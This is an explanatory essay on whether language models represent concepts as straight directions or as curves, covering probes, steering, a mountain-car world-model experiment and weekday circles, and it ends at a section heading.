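# Why Straight Directions May Not Capture Every Concept in a Language Model

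## What does it mean to say that a concept is a direction?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a neural network represents properties of its input as directions in a space of numbers, and the distance along a direction gives the strength of the property. Much of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, either tests this hypothesis or assumes it. Since 2024, several groups have reported that language models represent some concepts along circles, spirals and other curves, and researchers disagree about how much of the hypothesis those reports challenge.

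A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand, called its activations. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. Several thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can draw, but where lengths, angles and straight lines are still exactly defined. Researchers call this activation space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a single point in activation space, also called a vector, can represent many features at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose vector extends far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

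### Reading and writing along a direction

To read a concept from an activation, we take the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction. This means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. When the direction has length 1, the dot product gives how far the activation extends along it.

Suppose a layer holds only two numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for positive sentiment. If a film review produces the activation (2, 1), its sentiment reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Writing means adding some amount of the same direction. Adding three units, or (1.8, 2.4), moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading by three, to 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 3.4 = 5. The perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) might stand for formality. The formality reading is 1 both before and after the edit, so changing sentiment has not affected it.

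*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave this picture the form most researchers now know. If the features of an input have strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and each has its own direction W₁, W₂, W₃, …, then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …. Only this sum has to be linear, and the strengths are almost certainly non-linear functions of the text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reduces the hypothesis to the claims that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that the scale of a vector gives the intensity of its concept.

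The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, on which all features are linear directions, and a weak version, on which some are. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) adopt this distinction, which Smith drew in 2024, in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) softens "all" to "all or the vast majority", so that a single counterexample does not refute the strong version. Lee and colleagues point out that defenders of the weak version can always reply that a curved feature was never among the "some". They propose that anyone who asserts the hypothesis should name the model, layer, feature and data for which it is supposed to hold.

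### Why the idea took hold

The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

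A second reason to think that concepts are directions came from the architecture of neural networks. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, which is a linear operation, and then applies a simple non-linear function to each result. Each neuron in the next layer therefore starts by taking a dot product, so it can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Elhage and colleagues argued that a non-linear code would take several layers to decode, and that separate directions help a network generalise to inputs unlike its training examples. They offered the first claim as an intuition and did not prove it.

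A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and language involves far more concepts than any layer has dimensions. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only almost perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with n. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that any given text contains few of the features, so they seldom interfere with one another.

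Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually all present, the network represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 causes a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two. The network's output step replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the −0.81 readings, but the 0.31 readings remain as errors unless the network offsets them.

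Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A large share of these assume the hypothesis to justify a method, without testing it. The theoretical support is also narrow, since the main proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to a network's last layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and this mismatch remains an open problem.

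### Four claims under one name

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims about different mathematical objects. They sort the family by the changes of coordinates under which each claim survives. For the question of curves a plainer division is enough:

- (a) A linear probe can read the concept off the activations.
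- (b) Moving the activation along a direction changes the concept in the output.
- (c) One direction, with intensity as magnitude, is the whole representation of the concept.
- (d) Every activation is a sparse sum of such directions.

Papers use the name for different items on this list. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses it to mean that features are single directions, which is close to (c). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses it to mean that a hidden state is the sum of its concepts' vectors, which is (d) without the sparsity. Readers can therefore easily mistake evidence for one item as evidence for another.

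A linear probe is a linear function that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the model's activations. They collect activations for labelled inputs, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and fit the weights that best predict the labels. Bereska and Gavves (2024) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a probe's score may reflect what the probe has learned to compute more than what the network represents. Restricting the probe to linear functions reduces this risk because they can compute very little.

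Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on how researchers define the property. In a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. But linear probes reached 99% when they tested whether a disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. The first probes made the model's code look non-linear because they tested for color, while the model linearly encoded whose disc it was.

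Even a perfect probe does not show whether the network uses the information. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a network forms a representation, which probes can show, from whether it uses that representation, which can be shown only by intervening on it.

Steering means changing a model's activation while it runs and watching the output. In the common method, researchers average the activations over texts that show a concept, subtract the average over texts that do not, and add a multiple of the difference to the model's activation. Like all linear steering, this moves the activation along a straight line. In the best-known demonstration, researchers increased a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

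*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the amount of steering when that amount is small, then levels off as it increases, forming an S-shaped curve. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that, under superposition, a direction that researchers estimate from a limited set of contrasting texts may also contain other factors that happened to occur alongside the concept.

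Yao and colleagues give an example of researchers using the word "direction" loosely. Arditi and colleagues computed a vector for refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline certain requests, by taking a difference of averages. They added the vector to activations at its full length. Separately, they shrank it to length 1 and removed the part of the activation along it. Both edits worked, and they counted both as support for a single refusal direction. Unlike the removal, however, the addition depends on the vector's length as well as its direction.

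A good probe may not make a good steering vector. The same vector served as both in the film review example, but that was a special case. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by the value of its feature, from linear accessibility, in which a dot product with the activation recovers each feature. The paper gives the example of two features, cat and happy, whose directions are not perpendicular.

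For example, suppose cat has the direction (1, 0) and happy has the direction (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). The dot product of this activation with cat's direction is 5 rather than 2, because happy also contributes to it. The probe (1, −1), which is perpendicular to happy, gives the correct strength for cat, 5 − 3 = 2. The corresponding probe for happy is (0, 1), which gives 3. Adding cat's direction to the activation gives (6, 3), which raises cat to 3 and leaves happy at 3. Adding cat's probe instead gives (6, 2), which raises cat to 4 and lowers happy to 2.

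Linear accessibility also requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues consider m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. An unrestricted decoder can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k, times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of m. For a linear decoder, the required number grows roughly with the square of k. Superposition is still possible in both cases, because for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But a network could store features linearly in too few dimensions for any linear probe to recover them all.

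**One direction per concept.** Even with a working probe and a working steering vector, claim (c) holds only if the activations for every intensity of the concept lie on one straight line once the contributions of other features are set aside. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had conflated this requirement with the separate idea that features add and scale. Researchers still disagree about whether the hypothesis needs this requirement.

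**Sparse sums.** Claim (d) extends the single-direction picture from one concept to everything in the activation. It underlies the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then multiplies each non-zero number by the matching dictionary direction and adds the results. The dictionary has more entries than the activation space has dimensions because the method is meant to undo superposition.

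Many of the directions that sparse autoencoders find make sense to human readers, which counts in favour of (d) as a working approximation, but so far it falls short as a complete account. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation. The reconstructions may miss rarer directions that a larger dictionary would catch, or structure that does not consist of separate directions, and we cannot determine which from the size of the error.

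### How a probe can read a curve

A concept can pass the test in (a) but fail the one in (c). For example, suppose a network places the five values of a 0-to-4 star rating at equal steps along the upper half of a circle with radius 1.

| Rating | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |

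A probe along (1, 0) puts all five ratings in the right order but spaces them unevenly, with a gap of 0.29 between ratings 0 and 1 and 0.71 between 1 and 2. The uneven spacing comes from the choice of a circle. If the network placed each rating t at the point (t, t²), on a parabola, the first coordinate would equal the rating exactly, and the points would still lie on a curve.

The five points do not lie on a straight line. The rating alone determines the second coordinate, so that coordinate is neither noise nor part of another feature. The probe would do even worse on a full circle, because no single direction can put the points of a closed loop in order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes such circles for the days of the week. It calls them multidimensional features, which need two or more coordinates and do not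 split into independent one-dimensional parts.

The usual way to look for such shapes is principal component analysis. It finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. Researchers use it to reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three for a picture, or to a few dozen before further work. It cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions, so it does not undo superposition. For the five ratings, the first component is the horizontal axis, with 78% of the variance, and the second is the vertical axis, with the other 22%. An analyst who kept only the first component would see five points in order on a line and conclude that the concept was straight. Olah raised a related worry in the same *Circuits Updates* that when the leading components show a clean shape, what looks like noise in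 the rest may be essential to the geometry.

The half circle is a simple example of a manifold, which is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat close up but may bend as a whole. The half circle occupies two dimensions, but one number is enough to locate a rating on it. We can measure the distance between two points on a manifold in a straight line or along the manifold, which gives the on-manifold distance. From rating 0 to rating 1, the straight-line distance is 0.77 and the on-manifold distance is 0.79. From rating 0 to rating 4, the distances are 2 and 3.14.

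This gap matters when someone tries to steer the network. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) writes linear steering from a starting activation h₀ to a target h₁ as (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, where t runs from 0 to 1. Between ratings 0 and 4, the halfway point is (0, 0). The probe reads 0 there, as it does for a rating of 2, but the network represents that rating at (0, 1), one unit away. The paper's alternative, manifold steering, moves along the curve and passes through (0, 1). No rating produces the activation (0, 0), so we can't predict from the geometry alone what the later layers will do with it.

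## What does the mountain car experiment show?

To learn how a network responds to an activation that no input produces, researchers have to insert that activation and observe the output. Wurgaft and colleagues did this in May 2026 for several language tasks and for one small network that predicts pictures of a car in a valley. The pictures make the effect of steering easy to see.

### A network that predicts the next frame

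Mountain car is a control problem from Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990. A car starts at the bottom of a valley, and a flag marks the goal on the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the driver has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, which documents a widely used software version, describes the car by two numbers: a position p between −1.2 and 0.6, and a velocity v between −0.07 and 0.07. At each step the driver chooses an action a, which is 0 for a push to the left, 1 for no push and 2 for a push to the right. The simulation then computes the next velocity and position:

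v′ = v + 0.001 × (a − 1) − 0.0025 × cos(3p)

p′ = p + v′

The cosine term represents gravity and is zero at the valley floor, near p = −0.52. At p = 0, where the right-hand slope is steepest, gravity reduces the velocity by 0.0025 per step, while the engine can add only 0.001. An episode begins with the car at rest between −0.6 and −0.4 and ends when the car reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps.

Mountain car is a standard test for programs that learn by reward, and according to *Chebyshev Policies and the Mountain Car Problem* it went 36 years without an exact solution. Wurgaft's group ignored the reward and trained their network on random sequences of actions, according to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Goodfire is an interpretability company where several of the group's researchers work. The network's only task was to predict the next video frame from the frames and actions so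 far. Researchers call such a network a world model.

The network first uses a convolutional encoder, which scans a picture for local patterns, to turn each frame of 128 by 128 colour pixels into 64 numbers. It joins these to 16 learned numbers that represent the action and passes them all to a gated recurrent unit. This unit keeps its own state of 64 numbers and updates it at every step, so it can carry information from one frame to the next. Finally, a decoder turns the updated state into a picture of what changes, and the network adds that picture to the current frame. For example, if the car rolls to the right, the decoder has to erase the car's left edge and extend its right edge.

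The curve in this experiment runs through the encoder's output, so activation space here has 64 dimensions.

### What a single frame leaves out

The encoder receives one frame at a time, and one frame does not show how fast the car is moving. In Olivier Sigaud's continuous-action version of the environment, the drawing code uses only the car's position to set where the car appears and how far it tilts. Suppose the car is at −0.5 and the driver does not push. At a velocity of 0.02 the car moves to −0.480, and at −0.02 it moves to −0.520. The current frames are identical in both cases, but in the next frames the cars are about 3 pixels apart at the network's resolution. The encoder cannot get the velocity from the current frame, so the recurrent state has to retain that information from earlier frames.

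The velocity score in the paper's appendix is hard to reconcile with this. Wurgaft and colleagues report that a linear probe on the encoder's output recovers position with an R² of about 0.95, meaning that it accounts for 95% of the variance, and velocity with an R² of about 0.90. An encoder that receives single frames could reach 0.90 only if position nearly determined velocity in the data, but a car that rocks back and forth passes most positions in both directions. The blogger orikabeli, in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, probed another small world model with a single-frame encoder. The probe's velocity score stayed close to that of an untrained network throughout the encoder and rose only in the later part of the model, which receives several frames. Perhaps the 0.90 comes from the recurrent state or from some regularity in the recorded runs, but the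 paper does not give enough detail to decide.

Even a successful probe for velocity would not show the shape of its representation. The paper fits a curve only to position, in both the main text and the appendices, so how the network arranges velocity, or position and velocity together, remains untested. A surface that covers both would most likely be in the recurrent state, but nobody has fitted one there.

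### A curve through the car's positions

To see how the encoder arranges positions, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 100 runs of up to 200 steps. They needed frames from the whole track, but a car that starts at rest and receives only random pushes stays within a few tenths of a unit of the valley floor for the entire run. They therefore picked one of two policies for each run. With probability 0.7, they pushed the car in the direction it was already moving, but substituted a random action 40% of the time. Otherwise, they alternated full pushes to the left and right, with a fixed period of 5 to 25 steps. The network's training data must also have covered the hills, because the decoder can draw the car there, but neither the paper nor the blog post describes those data further.

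They labelled each encoder output with the car's true position, divided the track into 100 bins and averaged the outputs in each bin. They then fitted a smoothing spline to these averages, giving more weight to bins with more frames. A spline is a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join without corners, and a smoothing spline may miss the averages slightly so that it bends less. Since an activation has 64 coordinates, the fit consists of 64 ordinary splines, each giving one coordinate as a function of position. Together, the splines define a function s that maps a position p to a point s(p) in activation space.

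This procedure would return a one-dimensional curve for any data, because averaging within each bin removes all variation except position. Assuming a curve is reasonable for this network, because only the car changes from frame to frame and its position determines its appearance, so the encoder's outputs vary only with position. Goodfire's blog post describes the outputs, before any fitting, as a string on which neighbouring points come from neighbouring positions.

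The string folds back on itself and its two ends nearly meet, so a car at the left wall (p ≈ −1.2) and a car near the goal (p ≈ 0.4) produce neighbouring activations.

### Steering from −0.4 to 0.4

In the main demonstration, the researchers moved the encoder's output from h₀, its value for a car at −0.4, to h₁, its value for a car at 0.4. They compared two ways of doing this. Linear steering follows the straight path (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, and manifold steering follows the curve through s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁), where u₀ and u₁ are the coordinates of h₀ and h₁ on the curve and t again runs from 0 to 1.

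Linear steering takes a weighted average of two activations, each a list of 64 numbers. Manifold steering takes a weighted average of two car positions and looks up the activation for the resulting position. Halfway between −0.4 and 0.4, that position is 0, so manifold steering uses s(0), the activation that the encoder typically produces for a car at 0. The researchers decoded 20 points on each path into frames.

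Along the curve, the car rolled smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, it became blurred or seemed to be in more than one place, and then jumped to the end position. The researchers call this jump teleportation.

Goodfire describes a second kind of jump, in which a straight path crosses a different valid activation and the car appears at that activation's position. This can be only approximately true in the paper's network, because the encoder ends with layer normalisation, which shifts and scales each list of 64 numbers to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Apart from a learned rescaling, this puts every output on a sphere. A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the inside and touches the surface nowhere else, so the path can come close to another valid activation but cannot cross it.

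Layer normalisation erases the length of the encoder's output, so this encoder could not have stored position as a distance from the origin along one direction. Because the outputs lie on a sphere, which contains no straight segments, the positions had to form a curve regardless of training. That curve could still have been a shallow, nearly straight arc, so the architecture explains why the positions curve but not why the curve folds.

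The blur may also come from the length of the activations. Points inside the sphere are shorter than any activation the recurrent unit received during training, and the unit may respond badly to the wrong length as well as to the wrong direction. The paper does not report a control that separates these two causes by stretching each point on the straight path back to the usual length before decoding it. If the car moved smoothly under that control, the fitted curve would not have been needed.

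### Is the bend already in the pictures?

The same kind of blur appears without any network in an image of only three pixels. On a screen three pixels wide, a car that fills one pixel can produce the images (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The midpoint between the first and the third is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows a car at half brightness in pixels 1 and 3 and nothing in pixel 2. A car driving across the screen would pass through pixel 2, straddling two pixels on the way.

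| Share of the way | Straight line | Path of a real car | Probe reading on either path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| ¼ | (0.75, 0, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| ½ | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| ¾ | (0.25, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| 1 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |

The last column comes from a linear probe with weights (1, 2, 3), which reads every real position exactly. The probe gives the same readings for the double images, so a researcher who looked only at its output would think both paths moved the car equally well.

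Straight-line distances in this example also don't show how far apart two positions are. Pixel 1 is √2 ≈ 1.41 from both pixel 2 and pixel 3, although the on-manifold distance from 1 to 3 is twice that from 1 to 2. Real frames behave similarly. In Sigaud's drawing code, the car is 40 pixels wide on a 600-pixel screen, or 0.12 units on a track 1.8 units long. Once two cars are more than about 0.12 units apart, they barely overlap, and moving them further apart hardly changes the distance between their images. A car that crosses the track covers 15 of its own widths, and the path traced by its images keeps turning into new dimensions.

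The encoder's input is a strongly bent curve. The encoder did not have to preserve that shape, since in the three-pixel example one linear step with the weights (1, 2, 3) turns the bent path into a straight scale. But training doesn't push a network to straighten a curve unless that improves its predictions, and this network also has to output an image of the car. Part of the bend in the encoder's output could be left over from the pixels.

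The encoder's activations for the two ends of the track nearly meet, and this closeness doesn't come from the raw frames. A frame with the car at the left wall is as far from a frame with the car near the goal as it is from nearly any other frame, so something in the encoder must have brought the two states together. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that both states are visually distinctive. In the drawing code, half of the car is off the screen at position −1.2, and the car is close to the flag near 0.4. But this doesn't explain why the encoder should give two different pictures similar activations.

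The paper does not report two simple comparisons that would show how much of the shape in the mountain car encoder's outputs comes from training. One would measure the same distances between the raw frames, and the other would fit the same curve to the outputs of an encoder with random weights. orikabeli used an untrained network as a baseline in this way and found that a probe on it accounted for about 20% of the variance in a block's position.

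The slope of the track may also explain the folding. The car's tilt and the pull of gravity both depend on cos(3p), which has the same value at −0.4 and at 0.4. Predicting the next frame requires the pull of gravity, so the encoder may well represent it. Suppose the encoder has directions W₁ for position and W₂ for slope. The activation for a car at position p is then pW₁ + cos(3p)W₂. As the car drives from the valley floor to the top of the right-hand hill, the second term rises and falls again, so the activations trace an arch even though both features are straight directions. Sorting frames by position cannot separate the two features, because position determines slope. A defender of linear representations could therefore argue that at least some of the curve is a sum of straight features that all depend on the car's position.

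### Distances along the curve and across it

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances in activation space with distances in what they call behaviour space. Each point in behaviour space is a probability distribution, in this experiment over the car's possible positions. They measured the distance between two distributions with the Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of their probabilities, divided by √2. As the car moves along the track, the distributions trace a curve, and adding up small Hellinger steps along it gives the on-manifold distance between two positions in behaviour space.

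They chose 50 positions along the track, which make 1,225 pairs. On-manifold distance in activation space had a correlation of 0.99 with on-manifold distance in behaviour space. Straight-line distance in activation space had a correlation of 0.06. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

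The correlation of 0.06 is much lower than for simpler shapes. For 50 evenly spaced points on a half circle, the correlation between straight-line distance and distance along the arc is 0.99. For a full circle, with distances measured around the loop from the first point to the last, it is about 0.6. A value of 0.06 means that the encoder's curve folds much more tightly than a circle, so the straight-line distance between two activations gives almost no information about how far apart the cars are.

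Yet the probe for position scored 0.95 on the same activations. No probe could order the points of a completely closed loop, so this loop cannot be completely closed. Its ends meet in a plot of the leading principal components, but the remaining dimensions may separate them enough for a probe to use. Alternatively, so few frames may have come from the ends that the probe's errors there hardly affected the score. Either way, the same encoder has a good linear probe for position and a layout in which straight-line distance is nearly useless.

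### How much of the agreement is built in?

Wurgaft and colleagues computed the mountain car network's "behaviour" distribution from the encoder's activations, because the network outputs pictures, which do not come with probabilities for positions. They took 128 reference points on the fitted curve and gave each position a probability proportional to exp(−d/0.5), where d is the distance from the current activation to that position's reference point. Each extra half unit of distance divides the weight by about 2.7. The calculation does not use the recurrent unit or the decoder, although the word "behaviour" suggests something that the network does. In the same paper's language experiments, the distributions are the model's output probabilities.

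In the three-pixel example, with the three real images as reference points, the same formula gives the midpoint (0.5, 0, 0.5) a probability of 42% each for pixels 1 and 3, and 15% for pixel 2. For a real car at pixel 2, it gives pixel 2 a probability of 89%. The midpoint's split between two places comes entirely from its distances to the reference images, though it looks like a confused belief. The paper reports that linear steering spreads the probability over more positions than manifold steering does, but this measure would spread out for a point far from the curve whatever the rest of the network did with that point.

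Much of the 0.99 correlation is built in for a similar reason. Moving along the activation curve changes the distances to nearby reference points at a steady rate, and so changes the distribution at a fairly steady rate too. A high correlation is also easy to get because both distances grow as two positions move apart. For example, two curves over positions from 0 to 1 could differ so that the length up to position p is p on the first and p² on the second. Equal steps in position would then cover almost no length on the second curve near the start, and twice as much as on the first near the end. The distances along the two curves would still have a correlation of 0.91. The 0.99 is higher than that, but the relevant baseline is much closer to 0.91 than to zero.

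The 0.06 figure is still informative despite this criticism, but its meaning is narrower. Because the two on-manifold distances are nearly proportional, the figure mostly compares distances across the activation curve with distances along it. This is good evidence that the encoder's curve folds, but not evidence about how the later stages use the curve.

The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They picked a path through behaviour space, started with a straight path in activation space, and adjusted the activations until the resulting distributions matched the chosen path. Across 30 pairs of positions, this reduced the paths' average distance from the activation curve from 2.22 units to 0.29, close to the 0.20 measured for manifold steering. But the distributions encode distances to 128 known points on the curve, and these distances determine a location in 64 dimensions, much as distances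 to a few known towers determine a location on a map. The researchers chose 128 points so that the solution would be locally unique. When they instead asked for the shortest path between two distributions, without regard to the curve, the recovered activations also left the curve. The reverse test therefore confirms that the optimisation works but adds little about the network.

That leaves the decoded frames as the only mountain car result that depends on what the later stages do. They are direct but slight evidence that the network draws a car smoothly for activations on the curve and badly for activations between its folds. The paper illustrates one pair of positions and gives no score for the sharpness of the frames or the location of the car. Because the decoder produces only a change to the previous frame, every picture also depends on the frame and recurrent state that the researchers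 combined with the steered activation, and the paper does not specify them.

Goodfire's interactive online demo of the experiment makes its frames without the decoder, by finding the 20 recorded activations nearest to the steered one and blending the real frames that belong to them. A blurred car in the demo means that the nearest activations come from different positions or that none is close. The demo also offers a third path, along the direction of a linear probe for position, and draws its frames the same way. The demo gives a good picture of the encoder's geometry, but the blur would look the same even if the decoder handled every steered activation perfectly.

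### From one car to a language model

The mountain car encoder, a trained network, represents one simple quantity along a folded curve, and a linear probe still reads that quantity well. This is a real case of a linear probe reading a curve, which the star ratings on a half circle illustrated with an invented example.

Goodfire concludes from the mountain car experiment that neural networks "often" do not represent the world as clean, linear directions, but one network cannot show how often this happens. Straight-line steering worked in another small image model, studied by orikabeli, which shows a mechanical arm pushing a T-shaped block. Adding a straight direction taken from a linear probe moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels and left the rest of the scene coherent. The test was informal and used only ten frames, all with the arm near the centre, so it may have covered only a nearly straight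 part of a larger curve. The arm's position was also readable along about 21 separate directions rather than one. Unlike the mountain car network's training, as far as the paper describes it, this model's training explicitly spreads its activations evenly in all directions.

Language models differ from the car network in their inputs and in how they normalise activations. A language model starts from a learned vector for each token rather than from pixels, and nothing in the token itself makes Tuesday closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. Any curve through the days of the week must therefore come from training, whereas the car's curve may come partly from how the screen looks. Most current language models also normalise activations on their way into each layer's components but let the running total between layers vary in length, so that total is not confined to a sphere like the one that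 forces the car's positions onto a curve.

Crowding matters even more. The mountain car encoder has 64 dimensions to describe one moving object, so it can use many of them for the object's position. A language model has no such room if it stores its features in superposition. Because the car experiment has no competing concepts, it cannot show whether a network that has to fit many concepts into the same dimensions would still spread one quantity over a long, folded curve. It also doesn't show how to find such a curve among thousands of others, because the researchers fit the spline using car positions they already knew.

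Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They chose concepts with a known set of values in a known order, and they name refusal, flattery and persuasion as cases they have not tested. Researchers can't label a refusal with a number, as they can the car's position (from −1.2 to 0.6), so even the first step of the method, sorting activations into bins, would need a replacement. Wurgaft and colleagues were able to test language models directly on weekdays, months, letters and ages, which do have an order, and to measure the effect on the models' output probabilities.

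## Do language models represent and use concepts in curved form?

The best-known curves in language models are the circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, which Joshua Engels and four colleagues described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024 preprint, ICLR 2025). The researchers first defined when a feature needs more than one dimension. A plot of a circle isn't enough to show this, because any two one-dimensional features also fill a plane when plotted against each other.

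### When does a feature need two dimensions?

Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input it applies to. The day of the week, for example, might assign two numbers to each mention of a day. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two groups, a and b, in either of these ways:

- The feature is separable, meaning that the two groups are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing how far north a place lies tells us nothing about how far east it lies.
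- The feature is a mixture, meaning that b is exactly zero for some share of the inputs and non-zero for the rest. Part of the feature then occupies fewer dimensions and never occurs together with the remainder. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own axis and no word referred to two breeds.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way. Points spread evenly around a unit circle are irreducible. Their coordinates are not independent, because the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal coordinate is 1, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. A sizeable share of the points also can't lie on one line, because a line meets a circle at most twice.

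Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so the researchers replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much we can learn about one quantity from another, and it is zero when they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of activations that fits into a thin band around some line. The band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the activations' typical distance from it. A good candidate for a multidimensional feature has a low mixture index and a high separability index, which, despite the name, means that the feature is hard to separate.

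### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates. A dictionary with only two directions for the plane of the weekdays would need both to rebuild most days, and the training penalty discourages using more directions than necessary. The dictionary is therefore likely to learn many directions in that plane, each close to a few of the points. Directions that lie close together should then reveal a shared feature.

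The researchers grouped dictionary directions by the angles between them, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the results in the leading principal components. They found circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component gave the feature's intensity, so the full shape resembles a cone more than a flat ring.

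Ranked by the two scores together, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranking supports their choice but is not how they found the groups. Months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. The researchers found few other multidimensional features that they could interpret, and could not tell whether their method had missed some or few exist.

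### Changing the day on the circle

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked models to do arithmetic with weekdays and months. The weekday task, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", has 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven. The month task has 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday questions and 125 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing among the valid answers would give. GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so a model can have a clear circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

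In Mistral and Llama, the researchers edited the activation on the token for the day. They fitted a circular probe, a linear map from the five leading principal components to a point on a circle, with each day at its own angle. To change Monday to Thursday, they put the activation at Thursday's angle and replaced everything else in it with the average over all questions, so that only the position on the circle carried information about the day. If the model reads the day from the circle, it should now answer Saturday instead of Wednesday when asked what day is two days from Monday.

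They measured the result by subtracting the new answer's logit from the original answer's, where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. They compared the circle edit with copying the whole activation from a question about the new day, copying only its five leading components, and inserting only the average. In the early layers, the circle edit worked almost as well as copying the whole activation, especially for weekdays. It also usually worked better than copying the five components.

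That last comparison is not quite fair, because the circle edit replaces the rest of the activation with an average, while copying five components leaves the rest unchanged, including any other traces of Monday. Part of the circle edit's advantage may come from removing those traces.

Edits in the plane of the sparse autoencoder's circle also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, they gave an average logit difference of −2.01, where a negative number means that the new answer is ahead. A probe fitted to the weekday questions gave −2.58. But the autoencoder's plane, which had not been fitted to those questions, was more robust when the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting them. It gave −2.32, while the probe gave 0.03.

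These experiments are good evidence that both models read the starting day from a circle. They don't show how the models get from Monday to Wednesday. The edits act on the day's token, and the model doesn't copy the day to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer, until around layers 15 to 17.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

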